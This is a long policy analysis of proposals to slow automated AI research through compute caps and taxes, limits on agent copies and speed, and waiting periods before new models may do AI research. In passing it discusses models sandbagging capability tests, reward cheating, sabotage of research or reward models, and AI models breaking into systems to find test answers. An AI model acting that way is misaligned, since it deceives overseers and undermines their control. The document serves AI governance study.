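Suppose research becomes dangerous above 100 units of compute a year. A regulator sets a tax that it expects to hold research at 90 units, but the companies value research more than it thought and use 120. If the danger is losing control of an AI system, that mistake could be catastrophic. A cap at 90 would have kept research below the dangerous level, and the main harm from a badly chosen cap would have been lost research and revenue.

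If the harm is that people have too little time to adapt to new technology, going from 90 to 120 units makes it somewhat worse, but no disaster begins at 100. An advantage of a tax in this case is that companies give up their least valuable research first. The tax also raises money that a government can spend on helping people adapt. Calero would therefore use a cap for misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and a tax for slower social harms.

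The argument for a tax weakens if the companies willing to pay most are also running the riskiest research. Calero thinks this could happen with feedback loops in AI software, where the most dangerous work may also be the most profitable. A fixed tax would also slow companies less over time, as better methods made each unit of research worth more. He sees this as partly a benefit because it releases some of the overhang, but the regulator would have to keep raising the tax to maintain the same slowdown.

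Tradable permits, which governments use to limit carbon emissions, combine a fixed total with a market price. Calero finds them less attractive for AI. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a company emits it, while a FLOP used at the frontier may be far more dangerous than one used by a startup. Trading could move compute to the developers whose progress the cap was meant to slow.

### Aguirre's limits on individual systems

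Aguirre proposes compute limits to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. They apply to AI systems instead of companies' research budgets. He would initially cap the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both caps. When he proposed them in 2025, no existing AI system had used 10^27 FLOP in training.

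Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how to count the compute. An auditor starts from an output and works back through every computation that could have changed it. The total includes training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If a larger model was used to train a smaller one, the larger model's training counts too. The tracing stops where a person significantly changed the input.

The limit of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to a connected AI system, which may contain several models and other software. An auditor calculates the system's rate by dividing the compute that goes into its next output by the time since its last one. For a single model running steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it. Aguirre treats 10^18 FLOP per second as about 1,000 H100s doing inference, so the limit would be about 100,000 H100s, or half that many at the chip's rated low-precision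 speed. A system running at the limit would take 10^7 seconds, nearly four months, to perform 10^27 operations.

It is less clear how this would restrict research agents. A thousand agents that build on one another's code would probably count as one system, because Aguirre wants auditors to assume that earlier computations affected later ones unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise. Agents working on unrelated projects could each have their own limit. The rule would therefore restrict a large coordinated team of agents much more than the same number of agents working separately.

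It would restrict ordinary experiments even less. If a developer trains many trial models and discards most of them, the discarded ones don't count towards the total for the model it keeps. Since experiments use far more compute than final runs, a developer could comply with both limits and still use an enormous amount of compute for research. Aguirre's training limit works much like Calero's backstop, though it also counts the compute used to prepare data.

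However, the exception for discarded trials depends on human judgement. If an agent chose the best of a hundred trial models, the other ninety-nine would presumably count toward the limit. So would the inference of agents that wrote the training code, unless people had changed that code significantly. The same limit would therefore become stricter as a developer handed more of its research to AI.

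Aguirre expects compute limits to become less effective as technology improves. He cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI improved at that rate, 10^27 FLOP would achieve as much after two years as about 6 × 10^27 FLOP did at the start. Cheaper and faster chips would also bring smaller clusters under the rules, and he expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He would therefore combine the limits with strict legal liability and licensing for the most dangerous systems.

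### What counts as research compute

The three designs count the same work differently:

| Design | What it limits | Failed experiments | Data generation | Rented outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Share of a company's compute left for capabilities | Count | Counts in-house; no buying AI-generated data | Outside the company's share, but subject to the data-buying ban |
| Calero | A company's yearly research compute | Count | Counts | Count |
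| Aguirre | Compute behind one system's outputs, and its running speed | Don't count if people discard them | Counts if it affects the output | Count if they affect the output |

Rented models could also weaken the customer floors, because two developers could meet the floors partly by selling each other research help. The ban on buying AI-generated data might cover this, but only if an agent's code counts as data. Calero would count spending on outside models. To convert that spending into FLOP, a regulator would need figures from the company that runs the model, because its customers see only a price and an amount of text.

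Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does. This definition would be hard to evade, but companies could no longer comply by moving compute to safety research or to serving customers. Westover and Sheffield want to keep both options, because safety work is useful and giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

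They would exclude some work but count doubtful cases, because they would rather include a project that doesn't speed up AI than miss one that does. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, which would probably settle Calero's question about the finance department. If auditors found the exceptions too hard to apply, they could start counting narrow safety projects or narrow product development as capabilities work.

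The unit of measurement also affects how much research computing a cap allows. Calero would count FLOP across all research activities, because he thinks companies could game a limit on spending or chip-hours. Dean and Larsen would have companies record chip-hours and chip types, then weight the hours to make different chips comparable. Without weights, a developer could get more research computing under the same cap by giving its newest chips to researchers and its oldest to customers. If the research chips were twice as fast as the company's average, 5% of its chip-hours would supply 10% of its computing.

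### Shares, amounts and rates

A cap set as a share fits companies of any size, and an auditor can check it without knowing how much compute is dangerous. The amount of compute it allows also grows with the company. Gan notes that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every six months. If a developer's compute grew as fast as that spending, a 5% share would reach the original 60 units after about 21 months, or about 15 months if the assumed leak from safety research is included.

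Limiting research to a share of compute also gives developers a reason to buy more chips. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, every 100 extra units of compute would allow 5 more for capabilities, as long as customers could use 70 of them. Gan points to earlier economic research showing that limits on a ratio, such as pollution per unit of output, can encourage companies to expand. A share also affects companies differently depending on their business. A research company with no product couldn't meet a 70% customer floor, while a company with a popular chatbot might need to change much less.

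A cap set as an absolute amount, 5 units in the example, would still be 5 units two years later, although better methods would let the developer do more with them. But the regulator has to choose the number and decide when to change it. Calero would let caps rise on a schedule that officials could speed up or slow down.

A yearly allowance also lets the developer choose when to use its compute. A developer allowed 120 units a year could use 10 a month, or it could use 60 in a single month just after finishing a powerful new model. A cap on the rate would prevent that burst, which matters if the main worry is sudden acceleration, because the most dangerous research might take place in only a few weeks. A regulator could get most of the same protection by setting the allowance monthly.

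### Capping agents or all research

A narrower cap could apply only to agent inference. It would limit the AI systems that help build their successors while leaving human researchers free to run experiments. That would be less disruptive than cutting all research compute, so people who worry mainly about an intelligence explosion might prefer it.

But the developer could then move the freed compute to other research. Suppose 10 of the 60 units of research compute run agents, again an invented figure, and a cap cuts this to 5. The other 5 can go to experiments or a larger training run, so total research compute stays at 60. Progress would slow only to the extent that the lost agents would have contributed more than the extra experiments. If chips for experiments were already the main bottleneck, the developer might lose very little.

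A cap on all research compute prevents this substitution because every chip that runs an agent takes capacity from training and experiments. The cap also covers work that looks like agent inference but serves another purpose, such as the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, so auditors don't have to tell the two apart. However, it restricts research by people as well as by AI.

A cap on the FLOP used by agents would also weaken as inference needed less compute. If a new method halved the compute each agent needed, the developer could run twice as many agents under the same cap.

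## Limiting the number of copies

A rule could limit the number of agents instead of the compute they use. Under a compute cap, a developer could run more agents if each one needed fewer FLOP, but a limit on the number of agents would prevent that.

A number of copies is also easy to picture, because it resembles the size of a workforce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a copy limit would cap that country's population. Lawmakers who find it hard to picture 10^20 FLOP per second can compare 100,000 agents with the combined staff of the frontier developers, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts at about 10,000 people.

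The number of agents also affects how well people can supervise them. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, cites OpenAI figures showing that the company's typical researcher ran four agents in parallel in mid-August. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human help. A researcher can't run very many agents while they need help that often. A copy limit would matter more once agents no longer need help, because one person could then start a hundred of them and check none. A regulator could set the limit as a ratio, such as ten agents per researcher.

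Large groups of agents might also coordinate in ways a few could not, for example by searching a whole company network for weaknesses at once. A copy limit makes such groups smaller, but small groups can do damage too. A limit in the thousands would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began with models looking for the answers to a test.

Almost nobody has proposed a legal limit on copies, and no developer or government is known to have adopted one. The nearest proposals are the hardware controls that Aguirre describes in Keep the Future Human. Chips could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of the cluster a group of agents could share. They could also require a new licence after a set amount of inference, or hold a model below a set speed, but none of these controls counts copies.

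### How compute becomes copies

The number of copies a developer can run depends on its chips, the model and how fast each copy works. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word. To produce a token, a model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Active parameters are the numbers in the model that take part in producing that token, and many large models use only a fraction of their numbers at a time. Chips also fall well short of their peak speed in practice. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that goes to useful work. Together these give:

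copies = (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 50,000 H100s, performs 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second at 20% utilisation. A model with 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) active parameters needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second. The cluster can therefore run one million copies. Aguirre proposes the same 10^20 FLOP per second as the limit for one connected system, so his rule could still let about a million of these copies work together.

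The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5% to 30% and estimated that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. At 50 tokens a second, the same cluster runs from about 170,000 copies with the least favourable values to 6 million with the most favourable.

The formula also leaves out reading input, which makes up much of an agent's work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions on different chips. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input, while the output is often only a few hundred. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so the chips can store the results of processing it and reuse them. But these stored results take up memory for every copy, and in long sessions the chips may reach the limits of their memory or data transfer speed before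 they reach the limit of their arithmetic. The real number of copies would then be lower than the formula gives at a typical utilisation.

### What a headcount misses

Suppose a law limits the developer in the example to 100,000 copies, down from a million. By the formula, its chips can then run each copy at 500 tokens a second instead of 50. The developer obeys the law, but its agents together still write 50 million tokens a second.

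In practice, running fewer copies would waste some of a chip's capacity, because the chip loads the model's parameters from memory and uses them for many copies at once. Adding agents to a system increases the total text it writes but slows each agent down. Artificial Analysis measures this trade-off by adding agents until their output falls below a target speed. Its targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. The highest is only nine times the lowest, so making each copy of a large model ten times faster may be unrealistic. If so, a tenfold cut in copies would reduce total output, though by less than tenfold.

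The developer could also run a better model for each permitted copy, since a copy of Mythos Preview would count the same as a copy of the much weaker Claude Opus 4.

An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate sessions that do the work and report back. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* draws on real Claude Code sessions that include subagents. If a rule counts only the agents that people start, one permitted agent could direct fifty uncounted subagents. Counting every session would include them, but the rule would still need to account for a session that drafts twenty answers in parallel and keeps the best one.

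Even an honest count of agents is a poor measure of how long they work. OpenAI's research staff logged about 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. Tunguz interprets this as running time, which comes to about 25 hours. Four agents running nonstop would log 96 hours a day, so a limit of four agents per researcher would allow nearly four times as much work.

### Limits on tokens and on speed

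A limit on total tokens closes several of these gaps. Under a limit of 5 million tokens a second, a developer could run 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, or 10,000 copies at 500. The limit would also count helpers' tokens and the drafts that a session discards.

But a token from a large model would count the same as a token from a small one, so the developer would have a reason to run the largest model it could. The number of tokens a job needs also varies. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. If a later model needed a tenth as many, the same allowance would cover ten times the work. The rule would also have to specify whether input tokens count. If they do, agents could use up most of their allowance rereading their own sessions.

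A speed limit restricts how fast each copy runs, but the developer can still run any number of copies. Adding a copy limit caps total tokens too, since 100,000 copies at no more than 50 tokens a second each can write at most 5 million tokens a second. The combination also stops the developer from using its whole allowance on a few very fast copies, which a token limit alone would allow.

The limits differ in how they treat the developer's likely responses:

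| Response | Copy limit | Total token limit | Speed limit | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run each copy faster | Allows it | Fewer copies can run | Forbids it above the limit | Fewer copies can run |
| Have agents call helpers | Allows it unless helpers count | Counts the helpers' tokens | Allows it | Counts the helpers' compute |
| Use a larger model | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Fewer or slower copies can run |
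| Use a better model of the same size | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

Only under the compute cap does a developer already at its limit have to give something up to use a larger model. None of the four limits prevents it from using a better model of the same size, so anyone worried mainly about the agents' capabilities would have to restrict the models themselves.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

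Whether the speed or the number of copies matters more depends on how much of the research has to happen in order. Suppose a problem has twenty steps, and an agent needs a million tokens to think through each one. If the steps are independent, twenty copies running at 50 tokens a second finish in about 5.6 hours, and so do two copies running at 500 tokens a second and taking ten steps each.

If each step depends on the result of the previous one, nineteen of the slow copies have nothing to do. One slow copy needs about 4.6 days for all twenty steps, while one fast copy needs about 11 hours. So for the same number of tokens per second, a few fast copies do at least as well as many slow ones, and they finish sequential work much sooner.

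A developer under a copy limit would therefore run its copies as fast as its chips allowed. Under a compute cap, it would have to be more selective about which copies to run fast, because speed reduces total output somewhat. It would probably use fast copies for sequential problems and slower ones for routine work.

Experiments reduce the advantage of speed. If each of the twenty steps ends with a ten-hour training run, the slow copy takes 311 hours and the fast one 211. Thinking ten times as fast then makes the research only about 1.5 times as fast. A speed limit would have the largest effect on work that involves little waiting, such as writing code or proving theorems.

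Speed also determines how much an agent can do before anyone reacts. In OpenAI's September incident, human reviewers stepped in after about 18 minutes. A copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce 54,000 tokens in that time, and a copy ten times faster would produce 540,000. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. By that estimate, the faster copy would do more than two working days of human thinking before the reviewers stepped in.

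The same estimate weakens the argument that limiting the number of copies would make them easier to supervise. At 50 tokens a second, one copy running nonstop writes 4.3 million tokens a day, about 18 times as much as a person could think through, so nobody could follow everything it wrote. Supervisors would have to rely on samples, summaries and other models whether the developer ran a thousand copies or a million, although with fewer copies they could check a larger share of the output.

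### How many AI workers a developer could run

For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It began with the number of tokens GPT-5 produced, about 19 trillion a day, and converted them into human workdays in two ways:

- Dividing by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a working day gives about 80 million workers.
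- On the software tasks, GPT-5 would need between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match eight hours of human work. Dividing by those numbers gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

The 7 million figure combines the two methods. Some earlier estimates instead divided a developer's compute by a guess at the human brain's processing speed. For OpenAI, that would give only about 100,000 workers.

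None of these figures is a count of copies. About 4.4 million copies running nonstop at 50 tokens a second would write 19 trillion tokens a day. Most of the tokens went to customers, so the estimate covers what OpenAI could have moved to research, not what its researchers used. A digital worker matches a person only on tasks the model can do, and Epoch AI warned that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

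More recent estimates are much larger, but they cover the whole world. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many chips factories could produce from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, so that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute. If we assume that one developer has a tenth of the chips, it could run 3 million to 17 million agents using the most capable models, or about 190 million using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

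Capacity for running agents is also growing faster than compute. Li calculated in November 2026 that it grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Each unit of rated compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Agents depend heavily on how quickly chips move data, which a chip's rated FLOP per second doesn't measure, so Li also compares chips by their memory and the connections between them (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

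This growth would also loosen a compute cap that counted chips by their rated speed, because a developer could run more agents under the same cap by replacing its old chips with new ones. A cap on the operations that chips actually perform would loosen less, because part of the gain comes from using more of each chip's rated speed.

A fixed copy limit would not loosen. If a regulator set it at the number of agents a developer could run today and the developer's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, the limit would then allow only about 22% of the copies the developer's chips could support. The developer could use the remaining capacity to run faster copies, larger models or more experiments.

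Developers might also reach a limit sooner than a regulator expected. According to Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month. Some of the increase may come from longer sessions or more expensive models. But if the number of agents doubled at the same pace, a limit of eight times the current number would start to restrict research after three months.

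## Limiting which models do AI research and on which tasks

A developer under a compute cap or a copy limit can still use its best model for all its AI research. People who worry more about the capability of research agents than their number have instead proposed rules that would keep the newest models out of AI research for a time, or away from certain tasks. The developer would keep all its chips, its researchers could run as many experiments as before, and older models could still help them.

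### Allowing only older or weaker models

Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, an AI may conduct or assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In April 2026, the rule would have restricted Anthropic's researchers to models that finished training by July 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, and kept them from using Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x and Mythos Preview about 52x, though the loss in speed across all research would probably be smaller.

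Under an age limit, the permitted models would keep getting better as newer models became old enough to use. The AI Futures Project's alternative would bar any model that scores above a threshold on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Research agents would then stay at the same level until a regulator raised the threshold, however fast the best models improved.

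A threshold gives developers a reason to make their models underperform on the test, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could train the model briefly on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use other AIs to search the developer's work for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

A date is harder to fake than a score, but the age rule also has a gap, because developers often keep training a model after they first use it. If the retrained model doesn't count as new, a company could keep retraining an old model and never wait. If it does count as new, even a small fix would put the model out of use for nine months. A company could also improve an old model without further training, by giving it better tools or letting it run longer on each task.

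One argument for the rule is that it delays the point at which AI systems doing research can sabotage that research or shape the next model to share their goals. The developer would also have nine months to study each model before using it to develop a successor. Testing could still miss a well-hidden goal, though a weaker model is probably worse at hiding one.

The rule also has more effect when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every nine months, the permitted model can handle tasks half as long as the newest model can. If the length doubles every three months, the permitted model can handle tasks only an eighth as long. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly, since they would expect it to have little effect. Based on its modelling, the group also projects that the rule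 would slow progress less than the group's compute floors would at lower capability levels, and more at higher ones.

### Giving the public new models first

Developers now often give a new model to their own staff long before anyone else can use it. Anthropic first used a version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from that summer. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton (2026) calculates from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, on average, from late February to late September.

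The nine-month rule would probably reverse this order. A developer could sell a new model as soon as it was ready but would have to wait to use it for research, so it would have little reason to delay the release. For example, Claude Fable 5 was public by about June 2026. If it finished training just before then, Anthropic's researchers could not have used it under the rule until about March 2027.

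*Beware delaying public deployment* argues for this order. If an AI becomes able to take over, its goals will depend largely on the internal models that helped build it. Tests before public release would then come too late, because the damage would already have happened inside the company. A large gap between internal and public models also means that outsiders learn late what AI can do, while a few people control the most capable systems.

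Early release also has drawbacks. Criminals could misuse a powerful model, and rival developers could use it for their own research or train their models on its output. The essay treats helping rivals as plausibly the biggest drawback. Developers could try to block customers from using a model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, but they would have to recognise such research in customers' requests.

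Brinton would go further than the AI Futures Project by letting developers use only publicly released models for internal research. The age rule allows early release but doesn't require it, so a developer worried about misuse could keep a model private for the full nine months and then use it for research.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a much shorter delay as part of a federal law on frontier AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passage. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh,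 2026).

Amodei describes using AI to build AI as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data or make the arithmetic on chips more efficient, which developers have relied on for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor builds the next. Amodei thinks no company should do the latter, and offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between the two.

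But a waiting period restricts uses of AI by date rather than by how dangerous the task is. During the wait, the new model could not even write a data filter meant to make later models more capable. After the wait, it could do any research unless another rule kept people involved. A waiting period could therefore slow the loop of AI improving AI, but it would not stop a company from eventually running that loop without people.

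Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh reports that the company can use the model immediately for safety and security work. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

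The security exemption could matter a good deal because it would let Anthropic use a new model to look for security issues from the model's first day. Anthropic has recently found and fixed more than 18,000 such issues in its own systems, and its models found a large share of them.

Two terms in the rule need clearer definitions. "Advance the frontier" could mean beating Anthropic's previous best model or beating every rival's model, and the second reading would exempt a model that only matched the best rival model. "After training" is also hard to apply, because a model can be useful before its training is complete. If the period starts only when training ends, the rule has to specify what staff may do with unfinished versions.

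### When the clock should start

The LessWrong user annawang (2026) proposes a more precise design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. The developer would compute a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact numbers) for each checkpoint it wanted to use and file it with an auditor. The X-day delay would start when the hash was filed. If the developer then swapped in a different model, its hash would not match the one on file.

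The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90. During the wait, staff could keep training the checkpoint but could use it only for safety testing. Anthropic's exemption is broader, because it lets a new model do safety and security work for the company, which annawang's rule would not allow until the wait ended. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if a model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained a corrected version.

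The proposal also tries to stop developers from avoiding the wait by improving their models in small steps. If a rule covers only models that are substantially better than the one before, a company could release ten small improvements and never trigger it. annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered the rule.

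The rule would be stricter if it also blocked further training. annawang decided against this because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods could also accumulate during the delay and be applied all at once when training resumed. However, a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so allowing training to continue would let it keep improving itself while it waited, as long as it didn't help with anything else.

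### How much of a model generation the wait would cover

How much a 14-day or 90-day wait matters depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos on February 24, and Fable 5 followed by about June. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) was writing with Fable 5.1 on September 12. That makes two new models in 200 days, or one every 100 days. This estimate is rough because it mixes an internal-use date with public-use dates and treats Fable 5.1 as a new generation. If Fable 5.1 was too small an improvement to count, the interval was at least 200 days.

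Dividing the wait by the interval gives the share of each generation during which researchers have to keep using the previous model:

| Interval between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 7% | 30% | 45% |
| 100 days | 14% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 days | 47% | Two full generations | Three full generations |

At the recent pace, Anthropic's own rule would cover about a seventh of the time between one model and the next. A legally required wait of 90 days would cover nearly all of it, so each model could not be used for research until about ten days before its replacement finished training.

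Even so, the researchers would not be far behind. If a new model arrives every 100 days and there is no wait, the best model they can use is between 0 and 100 days old, or 50 days on average. With a 60-day wait, it is between 60 and 160 days old, or 110 on average. A wait adds its own length to the average age, however often new models arrive. The effect on research depends on how much models improve during the wait. That improvement may be modest now but would grow if progress accelerated. If new models began to arrive every 30 days, a 60-day wait would keep research two generations behind.

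Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the reaction rate in a nuclear reactor. The comparison works if the wait stays the same length as AI progress accelerates, but it would fail if developers could argue that each improvement was too small to require a wait.

### Whether the wait is long enough

Häggström calls Anthropic's 14-day offer inadequate. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, and nothing useful happened during any of the waits, the rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days.

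The actual delay would probably be shorter, because research continues with the previous AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Häggström's method would give a delay of 360 days for a 60-day wait.

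Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time, whether or not it would be enough.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results for the AI Futures Project. He generously assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In the median projection, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland considers this "non-negligible" and values the practice it would give developers, but would prefer a longer wait. His results don't independently confirm those of Gould and Bostock, because both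 rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

Lifland also compared the 14-day rule with another delay that Anthropic announced the same day. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But because Anthropic's other research carried on, Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If that is right, two weeks without the newest model as a researcher, repeated with every generation, would slow progress more than one six-week delay in training.

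Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning. Releasing a powerful model is risky, but using it to build a more powerful one is riskier, so a company that doesn't trust its model enough to release it shouldn't use it to build the next one.

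This argument is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. If a company suspects that a model pursues hidden goals, keeping the model away from its successor's training is even more important than keeping it from customers. But a model that could help a terrorist design a virus might be too dangerous to sell and still be safe to use for fixing training code in a secure cluster. Patel's rule could also tempt a developer to release such a model too soon, because the developer couldn't use it for research before releasing it.

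The difference between Patel's rule and Anthropic's already matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a model could start doing research two weeks after training while the public waited indefinitely. Patel's amendment would keep it out of research for as long as the pause lasted, plus 90 days.

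### Whether the leader should wait alone

Häggström also criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the 60 to 90 days without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei worries that a company that waited alone for 90 days after each model could soon fall behind, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

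Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, suggested in June 2026 that only the leading developer should refrain from using its top model for frontier research. The leader can do this more easily than its rivals can. If its second-best model is about as good as their best, it would still do research with AI roughly as good as theirs, and would lose only the extra speed from its lead.

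This restriction would slow the most advanced research without an agreement among companies or a new law, but only while one developer was clearly ahead. Its rivals could keep using their best models, so the field would still advance at roughly the pace of the company in second place. If that company took the lead and refused to hold back, the slowdown would end. A regulator could apply the restriction to whichever company was ahead, but it would then have to compare models that nobody outside their developers had used, and every developer would have a reason to appear to be behind.

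### Approved tasks and exemptions

A developer could also use its newest model immediately but limit the tasks it works on. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing internal deployment. The primer recommends that developers adopt internal usage policies, which set out who may use a model inside the company and for what purposes.

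A developer could limit its newest model to a list of approved tasks, such as looking for security holes, reading the logs of other agents and answering customers' questions, and leave everything else to older models. A new kind of task would stay off limits until someone approved it. A list of banned tasks would instead let the model do anything nobody had thought to ban. The approved list is safer, but it is more disruptive because researchers often can't predict what they will need next week.

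The list also has to be specific. If it includes "debugging", a model could repair the code that trains its successor. For example, when a routine upgrade crashed training jobs at Anthropic, Claude fixed them in two hours. This was maintenance rather than research, but it probably got training running again days earlier.

Exemptions for safety work raise the same problem on a larger scale. For its nine-month rule, the AI Futures Project suggests letting the developer use new models for safety research only on compute reserved for published safety work, so that no one has to judge each project.

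### Tasks that serve both safety and capabilities

A task's purpose can be very different from its effect. Suppose Anthropic's safety team asks a new model to speed up its experiments, and the model makes the training code 20% faster. Of the 60 units of research compute in the earlier example, 3.6 go to safety and 56.4 to other research. If everyone adopts the new code, safety research gains the equivalent of about 0.7 units and the rest gains about 11.3, so a project meant entirely for safety helps capabilities research about 16 times as much.

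Anthropic's 14-day rule bars research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it appears to permit this project. A rule based on effects would forbid it, but nobody can know the effects of research in advance. A more practical rule might restrict where the results go. The safety team could use the faster code immediately, while the teams that train the next model waited until the new model's waiting period ended. An auditor would then have to track where the code was used instead of guessing at a researcher's motives.

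Safety results are harder to separate from capability results when the research is on reward models, which are AIs that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model that can recognise a dishonest answer, or a test passed by cheating, helps to train a safer successor. It also makes the successor more capable, because training no longer rewards shortcuts. Both improvements may come from the same scores, in which case the developer can't use one and hold back the other.

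Anthropic's repairs to its training environments in April raise a similar question. Anyone who wants safer models would want to repair environments that reward cheating. But those environments also waste compute on attempts that teach a model nothing useful, so a new model that repaired them quickly would also make the next training run more productive.

A reward model is a grader, so a model that works on one could use it for sabotage. Whether to exempt this work therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. Someone who wants to slow progress might allow work on a reward model that mainly improves honesty and adds little capability, but someone worried about sabotage would make reward models one of the last things a new model is allowed to work on. A general exemption for "alignment research" would let the newest and least understood model work on them.

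Even evaluations can serve both safety and capabilities research. A developer can use a good test of research ability to detect when a model has become dangerous, but can also train the next model to do better on the test. Keeping the test from the teams that train the models can reduce this problem.

Security testing and monitoring overlap much less with capabilities research. If only these tasks were exempt, developers would keep much of the help they now get from AI in security. They would lose AI's help with deeper alignment research until the wait ended, which matters little if the wait is 14 days but could be serious if it is nine months.

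### Moving resources when research becomes dangerous

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, would restrict research only if it became dangerous. Its plan has two parts:

1. The government and the companies work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each.
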